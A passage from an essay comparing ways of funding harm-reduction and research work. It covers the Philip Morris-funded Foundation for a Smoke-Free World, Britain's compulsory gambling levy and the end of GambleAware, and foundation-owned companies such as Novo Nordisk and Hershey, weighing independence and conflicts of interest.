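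Such parallels are hard to interpret, because people who sincerely believe e-cigarettes reduce harm would also oppose a ban. It would be more informative to know what the foundation did when harm reduction conflicted with the company's profits.

### The case for taking the money

Jean-François Etter, a researcher at the University of Geneva with no competing interests, interviewed Yach, board members, grantees and outside experts in late 2019. He criticised the foundation's secrecy and its reliance on one donor, but also recorded the arguments in its favour.

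Yach told him that he had looked for money elsewhere and could not raise enough. Few other funders supported harm reduction on this scale, especially in poorer countries. Burning tobacco causes the vast majority of its harm, so smokers who switch completely to products that don't burn it should be much better off. Etter thought that the WHO's preferred measures, such as taxes and advertising bans, had worked too slowly and achieved little in some countries. If he was right, turning down $80 million a year could lead to more deaths, and Philip Morris would keep the money.

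Critics could reply, as Barnoya and colleagues argued, that the company would reduce smoking faster if it set a timetable for ending cigarette sales, with penalties for missing it, and stopped fighting tobacco control laws. This is a good reason to doubt the company's motives. It is a weaker reply to Yach, because he could spend Philip Morris's money but could not make the company do either of those things.

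Supporters also defended the legal safeguards. Yach and the board members told Etter that the company did not interfere in the foundation's management or grants, and two grantees said the foundation had not interfered in their work. All of them had an interest in saying so. Still, neither van der Eijk and colleagues nor Cohen and her co-authors identified a grant that Philip Morris had ordered or blocked. They argued from the company's record and the power that the arrangement gave it.

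The strongest complaint is about the treatment of people who worked with the foundation. Marewa Glover, a professor in New Zealand, received a large grant to reduce smoking among indigenous people. Researchers at Otago University then tried to stop local health authorities from working with her, and the health ministry told those authorities it would prefer that they not work with her. Opponents also contacted the sponsor of the New Zealander of the Year award to try to stop her becoming a finalist. Other grantees and some board members also reported harassment, as did teenagers and teachers who had taken part in a student competition the foundation supported.

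This hostility helped create some of the faults critics then found. The foundation kept the names of individual grantees secret, saying it wanted to protect them, and critics called it opaque. Experienced researchers stayed away, and critics complained that the board knew little about tobacco. Van der Eijk and colleagues acknowledged that the reaction may have made it hard to recruit experts. Marian Jacobs, one of the board's few members with medical expertise, had resigned after "pressure and personal attacks", according to the minutes. The lack of experts on the board is therefore poor evidence that the foundation did not want any.

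Defenders can also object that the refusals amount to guilt by association. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* welcomes the near-universal rejection of the foundation and attributes it entirely to the foundation's funding and role as an industry proxy, rather than to its positions. Supporters of harm reduction could say this proves their point, since it means nobody had to consider whether the foundation was right.

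The objection applies more strongly to some refusals than to others. A school that turns down a grant is deciding what to attach its name to, and its researchers can still read whatever the foundation publishes. A journal that rejects a grantee's paper unread is withholding evidence that may be sound from its readers. Editors have a reason to do so, because publication in a respected journal can improve a tobacco company's reputation whatever the paper finds. None of this justifies harassing a researcher, and no refusal policy requires it.

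Among the foundation's critics, Legg and colleagues and several of Cohen's co-authors disclosed funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which pays for tobacco control and had publicly denied that it would support the foundation. If a funder's preferences were enough to discredit research, their work would be suspect too. But Bloomberg does not sell a competing product and has no history of deceiving scientists comparable to the tobacco industry's. The case for refusing money therefore depends on an industry's record and incentives, and does not automatically extend to every funder with an opinion.

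### After Philip Morris stopped paying

The company's payments fell long before the twelve years were up, from $45 million in 2020 to $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022, when the agreement allowed up to $35 million. The cuts were not necessarily a punishment, because the size of each payment depended partly on what the foundation needed, and it had struggled to spend its first $80 million. But the foundation had found no other significant donor, so a change of plan at Philip Morris could remove almost half its income in a year.

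Yach left in October 2021. Two years later the foundation announced that the pledge agreement was over. Philip Morris gave it $140 million in 2023, with $17.5 million in July and a final payment of $122.5 million later. Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* puts the company's total payments since 2017 at $407 million, well under half of the original pledge.

The new president was Cliff Douglas, who had led tobacco control at the American Cancer Society. He reportedly negotiated the split with Philip Morris before he took the job, though the terms are not public. In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It said it neither seeks nor accepts money from companies that make tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine products.

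The WHO did not change its position. In its *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024), it objected that the organisation was still using the company's money and that its activities supported a wider industry strategy to mislead the public.

A final lump sum does end one kind of dependence. Philip Morris can no longer threaten to withhold next year's payment, so a director who annoys the company does not put the budget at risk. The investments of the successor, Global Action, do not seem to tie it to cigarette sales either. At the end of 2024 it held $121.5 million in American corporate bonds. Tobacco Tactics mentions weapons and oil companies among the issuers, but no tobacco companies. Global Action would probably lose very little if smoking collapsed, so in that respect it is less entangled than a health foundation that holds a lot of tobacco stock.

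The organisation's directors could still hope for another payment from the industry. Their promise to refuse tobacco money is not in the bylaws, so the organisation could accept it again. Its assets fell from $129.3 million to $115.4 million during 2025, and at that pace they would last about eight more years. STOP's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Sheds Light* (2026), a brief by an anti-tobacco watchdog, reports only $5,821 in new contributions that year. If no other donor appears, the directors will eventually have to close the organisation or reconsider the promise. An irrevocable ban in the bylaws would remove that temptation, and the directors would lose nothing by adopting it if they intend to keep the promise.

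A lump sum also leaves in place the choices people made while the company was paying. Global Action still funds mainly harm reduction. Its largest grantee in 2025 was Knowledge-Action-Change, a British group that promotes harm reduction and has received more than $13.5 million since 2017. The staff may simply believe in the work, but Philip Morris helped decide which beliefs the foundation started with, and that influence can last without further payments.

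Under Douglas, the organisation hired people from public health to try to win acceptance, with limited success. He left in June 2025 during a restructuring, and several other senior staff left that year. STOP calculates that grant payments fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, to $13.1 million. It suggests that researchers may be turning the money down, though a foundation with no new income would have to cut its grants anyway.

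Some institutions do accept its money. In 2025 it paid about $160,000 to Cornell University to train researchers from poorer countries in the economics of harm reduction, and $169,000 to Northwell Health, a hospital system, for work with smokers in New York. In September Global Action to End Smoking (2026) announced a grant to the University of Chicago to help potential kidney donors stop smoking. Philip Morris seems to gain nothing from that last project except a better reputation for an organisation it founded.

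### What could have satisfied the critics

Some of the critics had once described conditions under which tobacco money could be acceptable. In 2009 Cohen and several colleagues published criteria for industry-supported research, including transparency and an independent research agenda. Yach said his foundation met these criteria, but Cohen and one of her co-authors replied that it did not.

The deans listed questions to help them decide whether to reconsider. They asked how the foundation set its research agenda, whether there was an "impermeable firewall" between it and Philip Morris, and how the company would use the foundation for its own benefit. They also asked how Philip Morris would show a real commitment to change, including by setting a timetable for phasing out cigarettes and immediately ending its opposition to the treaty's policies.

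The foundation could have answered the first two by publishing more and adopting stricter rules. Van der Eijk and colleagues asked for similar things, such as Yach's correspondence and contracts with the company and a conflict-of-interest policy that nobody could waive. But only Philip Morris could phase out its cigarettes. If the deans treated that as a condition, nothing the foundation changed about itself would have been enough.

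Full disclosure would not have satisfied van der Eijk and colleagues either, because they thought the private deal between Yach and the company had compromised the foundation from the start. They added that its directors were by definition people willing to take tobacco money. That objection applies to anyone who agreed to serve, however honest, so it cannot be used to distinguish a captured board from an independent one.

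This does not make the refusals unreasonable, since outsiders can rarely prove that money has swayed a decision. An organisation that judges each tobacco-funded project on its merits can also make serious mistakes, as scientists did with the earlier research councils. A blanket rule avoids those mistakes but rejects some good projects. Losing those projects is easier to accept when the industry has a long record of deception and researchers can find other funding. Researchers working on harm reduction in poor countries had far fewer other sources of funding than those in mainstream public health in the United States.

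The critics described one arrangement they would accept. Van der Eijk and colleagues wrote that the foundation would be comparable to a tax-funded programme only if the law had compelled the payments and sent them through a government agency or an existing independent body, which then advertised openly for staff. The deans cited a working example, the Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative. Tobacco companies had to fund it under a legal settlement with American states and had no control over how it used the money.

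## Replace donations with a compulsory levy, as Britain did for gambling

Since April 2025, gambling companies in Britain have had to pay a statutory levy, which public bodies spend on treatment, prevention and research. This is close to the arrangement that van der Eijk and colleagues said they would accept from tobacco companies. Before the levy, gambling companies funded much the same work with donations, mostly through a charity called GambleAware.

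### How the donations worked

Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, used to require every licensed operator to give money each year to at least one organisation working on gambling harm. Operators chose the amount, as the Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025) explains, and largely decided who received it. A company could meet the requirement with a token gift while a rival of the same size gave millions.

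GambleAware spent most of its money on other organisations' work and also ran its own advertising campaigns. It commissioned most of the gambling treatment in England outside the National Health Service (NHS), according to *Gambling*, a health minister's answer to Parliament (Dalton, 2025). Its budget relied heavily on a few big companies. When the UK government decided to replace the voluntary system, it thanked the largest operators for substantially increasing their payments in recent years. But it said that people also needed to trust the system, and that the voluntary one was "no longer fit for purpose".

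### Complaints about the donations

Leading figures from the gambling industry once had a say in how the charity spent the industry's donations. An article on PoliticsHome complained that when GambleAware was still called the Responsible Gambling Trust, its chair was a former chief executive of the bookmaker Gala Coral, and the chief executive of Ladbrokes was a trustee.

In *Fair Game* (2013), Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, three anthropologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, studied how industry money affects gambling research. They drew on interviews with 109 people, including researchers, regulators, treatment providers and industry staff. They concluded that the field depended heavily on industry support, that funders favoured banal questions, and that researchers who wanted to ask more critical ones could expect no funding. The project's *Final Report Summary*, on the European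 Union's CORDIS website, adds that companies reportedly shared data only with trusted academics who kept to "safe" topics.

These are people's accounts of their own field, and only comparing the studies themselves could show whether industry funding changed the results. But the interviews are good evidence that many researchers won't write a critical proposal if they believe nobody will fund it, so the funder never has to reject one.

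Goldsmiths' summary, *Fair Game*, also describes the idea of "problem gambling" as politically useful because it draws attention to individual gamblers and away from companies, products and government policy. The Good Law Project, a British campaign group that brings legal cases, later made a similar complaint about GambleAware's advertising. The political blog Guido Fawkes (2024), in a post attacking the group, quoted a passage in which it cited experts who thought the adverts implied that gamblers were "personally to blame for their losses". Advice on self-control may well help some gamblers, but it also costs operators much less than a campaign against their most harmful products would.

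The NHS stopped taking gambling industry money to treat addiction in 2022. The charity GambleAware had been paying part of the cost of NHS gambling clinics in London and Leeds. In February, Claire Murdoch, NHS England's mental health director, told the charity that this would end in April (Murdoch, 2022, *Ceasing of the dual commissioning and funding by Gamble Aware*). She thanked it for helping the clinics expand faster than they otherwise could have. But patients were uncomfortable using services that the industry paid for, and BBC News' *NHS stops taking gambling funds to treat addiction* reports that this "heavily influenced" her decision.

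The NHS could afford to refuse the industry's money because its clinics had received only £1.2 million of the £16 million that the industry paid GambleAware between April and December 2021. The charities that provided most other treatment had no public funding comparable to the NHS's. The NHS did not object to gambling money as such, and a year after refusing it, NHS England's *NHS response to gambling white paper* (2023) fully endorsed a compulsory levy on the same companies.

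In March 2024 two campaigners for gambling reform, Annie Ashton and Will Prochaska, complained about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Ashton's husband Luke had killed himself because of gambling. Good Law Project supported the complaint, according to its *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024). Ashton and Prochaska argued that GambleAware's long reliance on the industry had led it to adopt the industry's view of the problem in everything it did.

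The regulator opened a case and closed it in July without criticising the charity. It was satisfied that GambleAware was taking appropriate steps to stay independent of the industry, according to Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware’s independence and closes case* (2024). This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that donors were steering particular decisions, but a weaker one to the complaint about the charity's outlook, because trustees can sincerely choose a message that also suits the donors.

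### The charity's defence

GambleAware welcomed the outcome and quoted the regulator as saying that the trustees had also dealt with the risks to the charity's reputation. It called the complaint misleading and out of date, and had always said that the industry had no influence over its work. It also thought gambling companies should pay for the harm they cause, and had long asked for a statutory levy. Until the government created one, operators were the main source of money for this work, so refusing their donations would have meant closing services.

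The charity's final report, as described by the gambling trade outlet SBC News (2026), says that its treatment network of 22 partner organisations supported more than 110,000 people at its peak. Of those who completed treatment, 93% reported an improvement. That figure leaves out people who dropped out, who probably did worse, and some of those who improved might have done so without treatment. Even at a much lower success rate, the donations would have helped thousands of people.

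By the end, GambleAware was also calling for measures its former donors would dislike. In March 2026 its chief executive, Anna Hargrave, wrote to MPs calling for limits on sports sponsorship and a ban on television gambling adverts before the evening watershed. Operators' duty to donate had ended a year earlier, so the letter is weak evidence of how freely GambleAware could speak while it needed their donations. But Steve Hoare, an editor who writes about player protection, complained that the charity had taken up the "prohibitionist rhetoric" of anti-gambling campaigners while it was still lobbying for a central role under the levy. Campaigners, however, thought it was too close to the industry.

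### How the levy works

Operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm, defines as the money they keep after paying out winnings but before deducting their running costs. In other words, it is what their customers lose. The rates are higher for the kinds of gambling that do more harm, and they also allow for differences in running costs. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists them:

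| Type of operator | Rate | Levy on a yield of £100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% | £1.1 million |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £500,000 |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres and bingo halls | 0.2% | £200,000 |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming-machine suppliers | 0.1% | £100,000 |

Charity and council lotteries pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes, and the National Lottery is exempt.

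Suppose customers of an online casino stake £2 billion in a year and win back £1.9 billion. The casino reports the difference, £100 million, to the Gambling Commission as its yield. On 1 September the Commission sends it a bill for £1.1 million. The casino must pay in full before 1 October, and could lose its licence if it doesn't.

Half of the money, £550,000, goes to treatment. NHS England spends the English part, and the Scottish and Welsh governments spend the rest. Another £330,000 goes to prevention, which in England is the job of the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department. The remaining £220,000 pays for research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission's own research. A board oversees the system.

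The casino has no say in any of this. It can still donate to a charity it likes, but that doesn't reduce the levy it owes. In England, the UK government's *Preventing gambling harms* (2026) also requires councils to confirm that they take no gambling industry money before they can receive a prevention grant. This resembles the refusal policies in tobacco control, except that councils that follow it can get public money instead.

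The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. In *Gambling*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Murray (2025) said about 83% of that came from online and other remote operators. The lasting figure may be lower, because the Commission later decided that revenue from customers abroad did not count and promised refunds. NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* puts the levy at about £100 million a year.

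### The handover in 2026

GambleAware had hoped to distribute the levy money itself, but the government gave that job to public bodies. GambleAware's *Trustees’ Annual Report* (2025) records that the trustees decided in July 2025 to wind the charity up, and it closed on 31 March 2026.

The new system was not ready. Operators had paid their first bills by October 2025, but NHS England still had not announced its grants for the year when it took over treatment on 1 April. GambleAware spent £8.3 million in its last year keeping services stable. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026) summarises her other warnings to MPs: nobody was in overall charge, there was no published national strategy, and NHS England had turned down a single system for patient records. She feared that without one, staff could miss people at risk of suicide as they moved between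 services. Hargrave was defending her own charity's work, but her claims are specific and the new commissioners could answer them.

The government set up an emergency fund for groups that had relied on the voluntary system and failed to get levy money. According to DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*, the fund covered three months from 1 April.

Some services stopped anyway. GambleAware closed a support app with more than 10,000 users. Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, ended a free programme it ran with two partners and moved to paid subscriptions in England and Scotland. Gamban said OHID had refused to fund it because it was a limited company. But in November OHID added Gamban and six other organisations to its list of grants, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026).

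Other services carried on with new funding. The charity GamCare still runs the national helpline, now for NHS England. The treatment budget for England in 2026/27 includes £15.9 million for regional NHS services and up to £20 million for charities and similar groups, according to another ministerial answer, *Gambling* (Hodgson, 2026). For prevention, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Evans, 2026) reports provisional two-year grants, including just over £4 million for GamCare and £2.71 million for Gamban. Councils get a further £12 million for 2026/27. These early figures cover funding, not patients, so they cannot show whether treatment has improved.

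The disruption is mostly an argument for a slower handover. The government could have collected the levy and kept paying GambleAware's network for another year while the new commissioners prepared. But the disruption also shows a drawback of putting public bodies in charge. Gamban lost its funding because of a rule about its legal form, and getting it back took seven months.

### Money that still rises with losses

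Under the levy, the money for reducing gambling harm still depends on gambling. The levy is a share of customers' losses, so it raises more when people lose more. *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026* (Dawson, 2026) reports that the industry's total yield rose by 4.4% in a year. If the levy grew at the same rate, it would raise about £5 million more.

The losses also come disproportionately from problem gamblers and people at risk. The Good Law Project says that these people make up 5% of the industry's customers but generate 60% of its profits. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (September 2026) recommended a complete ban on gambling advertising and said that this would shrink the industry. Dan Waugh of the consultancy Regulus Partners has warned that policies which discourage legal gambling could undermine the levy. A charity that depends on levy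 grants might therefore have a reason to oppose an advertising ban.

That reason is weak in practice. Suppose a ban cut the industry's yield by a tenth, reducing the levy from £120 million to £108 million. If every grant shrank in proportion, GamCare would lose about £200,000 a year of its prevention money. Fewer people would probably need help, and ministers could make up the difference by raising the top rate from 1.1% to about 1.2% and the others in proportion. Under the voluntary system, a charity that campaigned for a ban risked losing a large donor, even if the campaign failed.

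A compulsory levy removes a company's power to punish recipients that criticise it. An operator has to pay the same amount whether the recipients praise it or try to shut it down, and it cannot move its money to a friendlier charity. The recipients still have a financial interest in the size of the industry, but no company can use that interest to influence any one of them.

Some of the power has passed to the government, which has its own conflict of interest. In April 2026 it raised the duty on online gaming from 21% to 40%, so it now gains far more from online casinos in tax than it collects for treatment. A charity that wants an advertising ban is asking ministers to give up some of that revenue while relying on public bodies for its grants. Operators can still lobby ministers over the rates. Parliament offers some protection, since MPs can make ministers explain in public how they spend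 the levy, and several MPs already have.

In the United States, the International Center for Responsible Gaming, formerly the National Center for Responsible Gaming, still funds research on gambling disorder through donations, largely from gambling companies. Independent scientists review the applications, which should stop a donor from picking a favourable study. But the companies decide each year whether to give, so the centre has a reason to avoid whole subjects that would upset them. As in tobacco research, peer review does not remove that incentive. Britain's levy gives research a fixed share of the money whatever the researchers choose to study.

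However, a levy does not give researchers access to the industry's data. Operators know who is losing heavily and on which products, and *Fair Game* found that they shared such records selectively. A researcher with a public grant may therefore still need a company's goodwill. The PoliticsHome article suggested making every operator's licence conditional on giving researchers access to this data. Researchers would face the same problem under a levy on AI companies if the companies controlled access to their models.

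## Own the company and give away its profits, as industrial foundations do

An industrial foundation controls the company whose profits it gives away, whereas Britain's levy keeps the people who spend the money separate from the companies that pay it. The foundation doesn't depend on a donor who can cut off its income, as the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World depended on Philip Morris. It can also replace the company's directors if it dislikes how the company behaves. That control would give a foundation that wanted to reform an industry a lot of power, but most founders wanted to keep their company going.

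### How the arrangement works

A founder irrevocably gives a controlling block of shares to a new foundation and writes a charter that sets out the foundation's purposes. Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that most charters combine the business goal of preserving and developing the company with a charitable goal, such as supporting research or education. The company's dividends pay for the foundation's grants.

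The foundation's board usually chooses its own new members, so the company's other shareholders cannot vote them out. Some charters give the choice to an outside body. Denmark's academy of sciences, for example, appoints the board of the Carlsberg Foundation. The company has a separate board to run the business, though sometimes the same people sit on both. At a minimum, the foundation helps appoint the company's directors and approves major mergers and share issues. It usually also wants a say on strategy and the choice of chief executive.

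Many foundations keep control with a minority of the shares, because their shares carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 A shares with ten votes each and 300 B shares with one vote each. A foundation that owns all the A shares and no B shares has a quarter of the capital but 1,000 of the 1,300 votes, or 77%.

The Danish authority that oversees these foundations can demand information, send in an outside auditor, refuse changes to a charter, and order a foundation to distribute money. But if a foundation's charter doesn't mention reforming the industry, the authority has no grounds to ask for it.

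Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies make up about 70% of the value of the Danish stock market and do half of the country's corporate research. They are rarer elsewhere, but some are very large. Charitable foundations own most of Bosch, the German engineering company, and the Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate. The charter of Germany's Carl Zeiss Foundation requires it to keep running particular businesses.

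### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The largest industrial foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. It dates from the 1920s, when the Nobel laureate August Krogh obtained the right to make insulin in Scandinavia. *Novo Nordisk and Foundation Ownership*, a paper on the company's history, describes how two rival insulin makers, each owned by a foundation, merged under the present foundation in 1989.

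The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which holds just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77% of the votes. Novo Holdings also controls Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microbes for industry. According to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025*, the two companies paid Novo Holdings DKK 15.4 billion in dividends that year. Novo Holdings passed DKK 6 billion to the foundation. With that and other income, the foundation awarded DKK 10.9 billion in grants and made DKK 0.9 billion in philanthropic investments, a total of about €1.6 billion.

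These are large sums, but small next to the foundation's wealth. At the end of 2025, its shares in the two companies were worth DKK 456 billion, and Novo Holdings managed another DKK 238 billion in other investments. The foundation pays many grants in instalments, and during the year it paid out DKK 7.7 billion, about 1.1% of that total. The American 5% rule would have required about DKK 35 billion.

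Danish law requires only a reasonable amount. The foundation's board must also hold back enough to buy new shares if either company raises capital, presumably to keep control. This leaves less money for grants.

Different staff handle the investments and the grants, but, as at the Gates Foundation, the two are not separate at the top. The same board sets the financial strategy, elects the directors of Novo Holdings and decides on the grants.

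In 2025 the foundation showed how much power its votes give it. Novo Nordisk's share of the world diabetes market had fallen from 33.7% to 30.1% in a year. In May, after talks with the foundation, the company's board announced that it would replace the chief executive. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, joined the board as an observer.

The two boards then disagreed about who should oversee the recovery. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that its directors had wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, while the foundation had wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors knew they could not win a vote and decided to leave.

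Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November, over objections that could not have affected the result. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that some investors protested about how the foundation had taken over the board. The California teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, opposed his appointment, according to Asianet Newsable. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended abstaining because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders".

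Sørensen stayed on as chair of the foundation. The annual report acknowledges that holding both posts breaks the governance principles the foundation and its companies had agreed to, and says he will hold both for no more than two to three years. So the foundation could set aside those principles when it thought the company was in trouble, and outside shareholders could not stop it.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the drug company's board in 24 days for commercial reasons. In its statement on the dispute, the foundation (2025) gave Sørensen the tasks of helping the new management restore the company's growth and finding his own successor. Neither task concerned the price of insulin or who could afford it.

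### Why a charity would keep a company

Standard financial advice would be to sell the company's shares and diversify, because a foundation with nearly all its money in one company can lose most of it if that company fails. Thomsen and Hansmann (2013) argue in *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* that founders would have told their foundations to sell if charity had been their main aim. Since most told them to keep control, the paper concludes that these founders cared more about the company's survival than about charity.

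Eldar and Ørberg give a more financial explanation, which is that a foundation keeps its company as a dependable source of cash. The foundation has to pay for grants every year, including years when markets fall. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a foundation that controls a company can have it pay a dividend when the foundation needs money. This can work even in a recession if the company sells something people keep buying, such as insulin or beer.

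Eldar and Ørberg argue in *Is It Really About Purpose?* that most foundation-owned companies behave much like their competitors, and that the good they do comes from the foundations' grants. They are responding to writers who present such companies as a more ethical kind of capitalism. They distinguish these companies from a smaller group that a non-profit controls so that the business itself serves a social purpose. Patagonia, the American clothing company, is meant both to fund grants and to serve a social purpose through its business.

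Two foundations that controlled drug companies made different choices about selling them. The Wellcome Trust, the British medical funder, originally owned the drug maker Wellcome plc. By the 1980s the company needed its profits for research and expansion, while the trust needed them for grants. The trustees sold their last shares to Glaxo in 1995 and spread the money over many investments. Novo Nordisk was short of new diabetes drugs in the 1990s and 2000s and considered several mergers. Its foundation refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave it much better off. The company kept developing the type of drug that became Ozempic and Wegovy, while rivals such as Roche and Eli Lilly dropped similar projects.

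Eldar and Ørberg may be right to credit the foundation's patience for that success, but it is one exceptional case, and the Wellcome Trust became one of Europe's largest charities by selling its drug company. Drug companies are also a less dependable source of cash than brewers, because patents expire and competitors catch up. For 2026, Novo Nordisk expected its sales to stop growing and fall by between 4% and 12%.

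The cash theory also cannot explain why a charter would forbid selling. A founder who cared only about income would let the trustees sell when the income became unreliable. Thomsen and Hansmann's explanation seems better for foundations like Zeiss and Carlsberg, whose charters tie them to particular businesses, while Eldar and Ørberg's suits foundations that are free to sell but choose not to.

The main danger with ordinary, income-earning companies is that a foundation will build up the business and give little away, as some American foundations did before 1969. This used to be normal in Denmark too. Eldar and Ørberg cite a government survey which found that 64.4% of the country's industrial foundations distributed nothing in 1982, and that the foundations as a group put 78% of their income into reserves. Parliament passed a law on foundations two years later. Eldar and Ørberg consider the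 problem largely solved and the remaining risk relatively small. Whether that is fair depends on how large a payout counts as reasonable, given that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's is low.

As in their criticism of American law, they worry more about pressure from outside investors. Their main example is OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring, whose non-profit board they think gave way to Microsoft. Even in an ordinary business, investors may want the company to reinvest when the foundation needs a dividend.

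### Do these companies perform well?

Economists expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer when the company makes more money and nobody can take the company over. Studies have mostly found that these companies do about as well as others.

In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Thomsen used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. He concluded that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those owned by families or dispersed shareholders. He described the same results more cautiously in his 2018 review, reporting no significant differences in return on equity, return on assets, or sales growth. The foundation-owned companies had higher profit margins, more equity relative to their assets, and steadier earnings.

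Later studies broadly agree. Thomsen and Hansmann compared foundation-owned companies in the Nordic countries with investor-owned ones, including pairs of similar size in the same industry. Profitability was similar overall, but the foundation-owned companies took less risk and grew more slowly. A study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, summarised in Thomsen's review, found that the large ones earned higher returns on assets than other large companies, while the small ones earned lower returns than other small companies.

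There is better evidence that foundations are patient owners. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare them with other owners. Foundations kept their companies longer, and those companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. The companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. The lower debt and longer survival are more informative than the stable ownership, which is close to true by definition when a charter forbids selling.

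Hansmann and Thomsen have also tried to explain why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They point to "managerial distance", the degree to which the foundation and the company are separate organisations with separate managers. They count distance as higher when few people sit on both boards, when the foundation owns more than one company, and when the company has outside shareholders. Companies with greater managerial distance were more profitable, and they think the link is probably causal. They suggest that trustees who stand apart from the managers come to think like owners and hold the managers to account.

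The Novo Nordisk Foundation would score high on most of this, because it has two listed companies with many outside shareholders. But it reduced its distance from Novo Nordisk just when it wanted better results, by making its own chair the company's chair. If Hansmann and Thomsen are right, that was a risky way to rescue the company, though sharing a chair briefly may do little harm.

Greater distance between a foundation and its company predicts higher profits, but it is not evidence that the foundation gives more away or that its grants are free of the company's influence. One component of distance, outside shareholders, may even work against a reformer. Hansmann and Thomsen associate them with better performance, while Eldar and Ørberg regard them as the main threat to a social purpose. Both can be right, because investors who push a company to earn more can also push it to drop whatever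 costs money.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the results on performance. Founders of struggling companies rarely leave them to a foundation, so the sample begins with unusually good businesses. An earlier study by Thomsen found that the companies' relative performance declined as they aged, as one would expect if a strong start explained part of their success. Companies that failed, or that their foundations sold, can also drop out of the data. Because foundation ownership hardly ever changes, researchers can seldom compare the same company with and without it.

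High average profits can also be misleading. A foundation that won't dilute its votes limits how much money its company can raise, so the company may fund only its best projects and pass over other good ones.

Danish savings banks are a counterexample. A law turned a group of them into ordinary banks controlled by foundations. Some of these banks took excessive risks and failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not paying attention.

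Much of this research comes from one centre at Copenhagen Business School, and industrial foundations have paid for part of it. The researchers have also published unflattering findings, such as the weak returns of small companies, so the funding is no reason to dismiss their work. But more studies by people with no connection to the foundations would be useful.

### The Hershey Trust's failed sale

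Even when trustees are legally free to sell, other people may stop them. Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, put his company into a charitable trust in 1918 to support a school for orphan boys. The school now gives children from poor families a free education and a home. The trust still has roughly 80% of the votes and 28% of the equity in The Hershey Company. It is exempt from the American limit on business holdings because it is not legally a private foundation.

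In 2002 the trustees voted to sell their controlling stake because they worried that the school depended too much on one company. Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey, Pennsylvania, describes what followed in *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*. Residents expected a sale to Wrigley, a Chicago competitor, to eliminate local jobs, and many thought the trustees were serving their own interests. They campaigned to "Derail the Sale". Pennsylvania's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state and was running for governor, asked a local court to intervene. The court halted the sale, ruling that it would harm the public interest. The trustees gave up, and several resigned.

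The trustees had a good financial case for selling. Their duty was to the school, and diversifying the endowment would have made the school's income safer. The people who stopped them were mostly defending the town and its factory, which had no claim on the trust's money but had come to rely on the trust's control of the company. Pennsylvania then changed its rules so that the attorney general must review any sale.

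Kurie reports that in the decades after the trust kept the company, it faced accusations of self-dealing, repeated lawsuits and further intervention by the state. He concludes that a charity can control a large company for the public good only under relentless outside scrutiny. The events of 2002 support his view that outside pressure is powerful, but they also show that it may serve people other than the charity's beneficiaries.

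A reforming foundation could meet the same obstacle. If it cannot change the company, its last resort is to sell, but by then employees, a town and local politicians may all have reasons to prevent the sale.

### When the purpose and the profit conflict

Many industrial foundations have the company's success as one of their official purposes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter requires it to provide a stable basis for the company's business as well as to support research, so trustees who protect sales of Wegovy are doing part of their job. In the terms used for conflicts of interest in medicine, the company is a primary interest as well as a source of money. Rules designed to protect a single purpose from a financial interest therefore don't fit these foundations well.

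An industrial foundation's charitable work often has little to do with its company's business. The Carlsberg Foundation supports science, the arts and culture, none of which requires its company to sell less beer. The overlap is much greater at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which aims, among other things, to improve the prevention and treatment of diabetes, obesity and related heart disease. Its company sells drugs for those conditions.

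Much of this research would help both patients and the company. A study of how obesity damages the heart, for example, could help anyone develop better treatments. Their interests diverge when a study might show that a cheap older drug works nearly as well as a new one, that patients can safely stop treatment, or that a change in food policy would prevent many cases. A neutral funder would want to know all of these things. The foundation might too, but if such findings cut the value of its shares in the two companies by a tenth, it would lose about DKK 46 billion, more than four years of grants at the 2025 rate.

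Nothing here shows that the foundation has avoided such studies. In 2025, 73% of its grant money went to purposes other than medical research, including DKK 1.2 billion connected with Denmark's green transition. Researchers compete openly for some of the medical research money. The foundation publishes the names of its grantees and the amounts they receive, but outsiders cannot see which proposals it turned down or which studies researchers never proposed.

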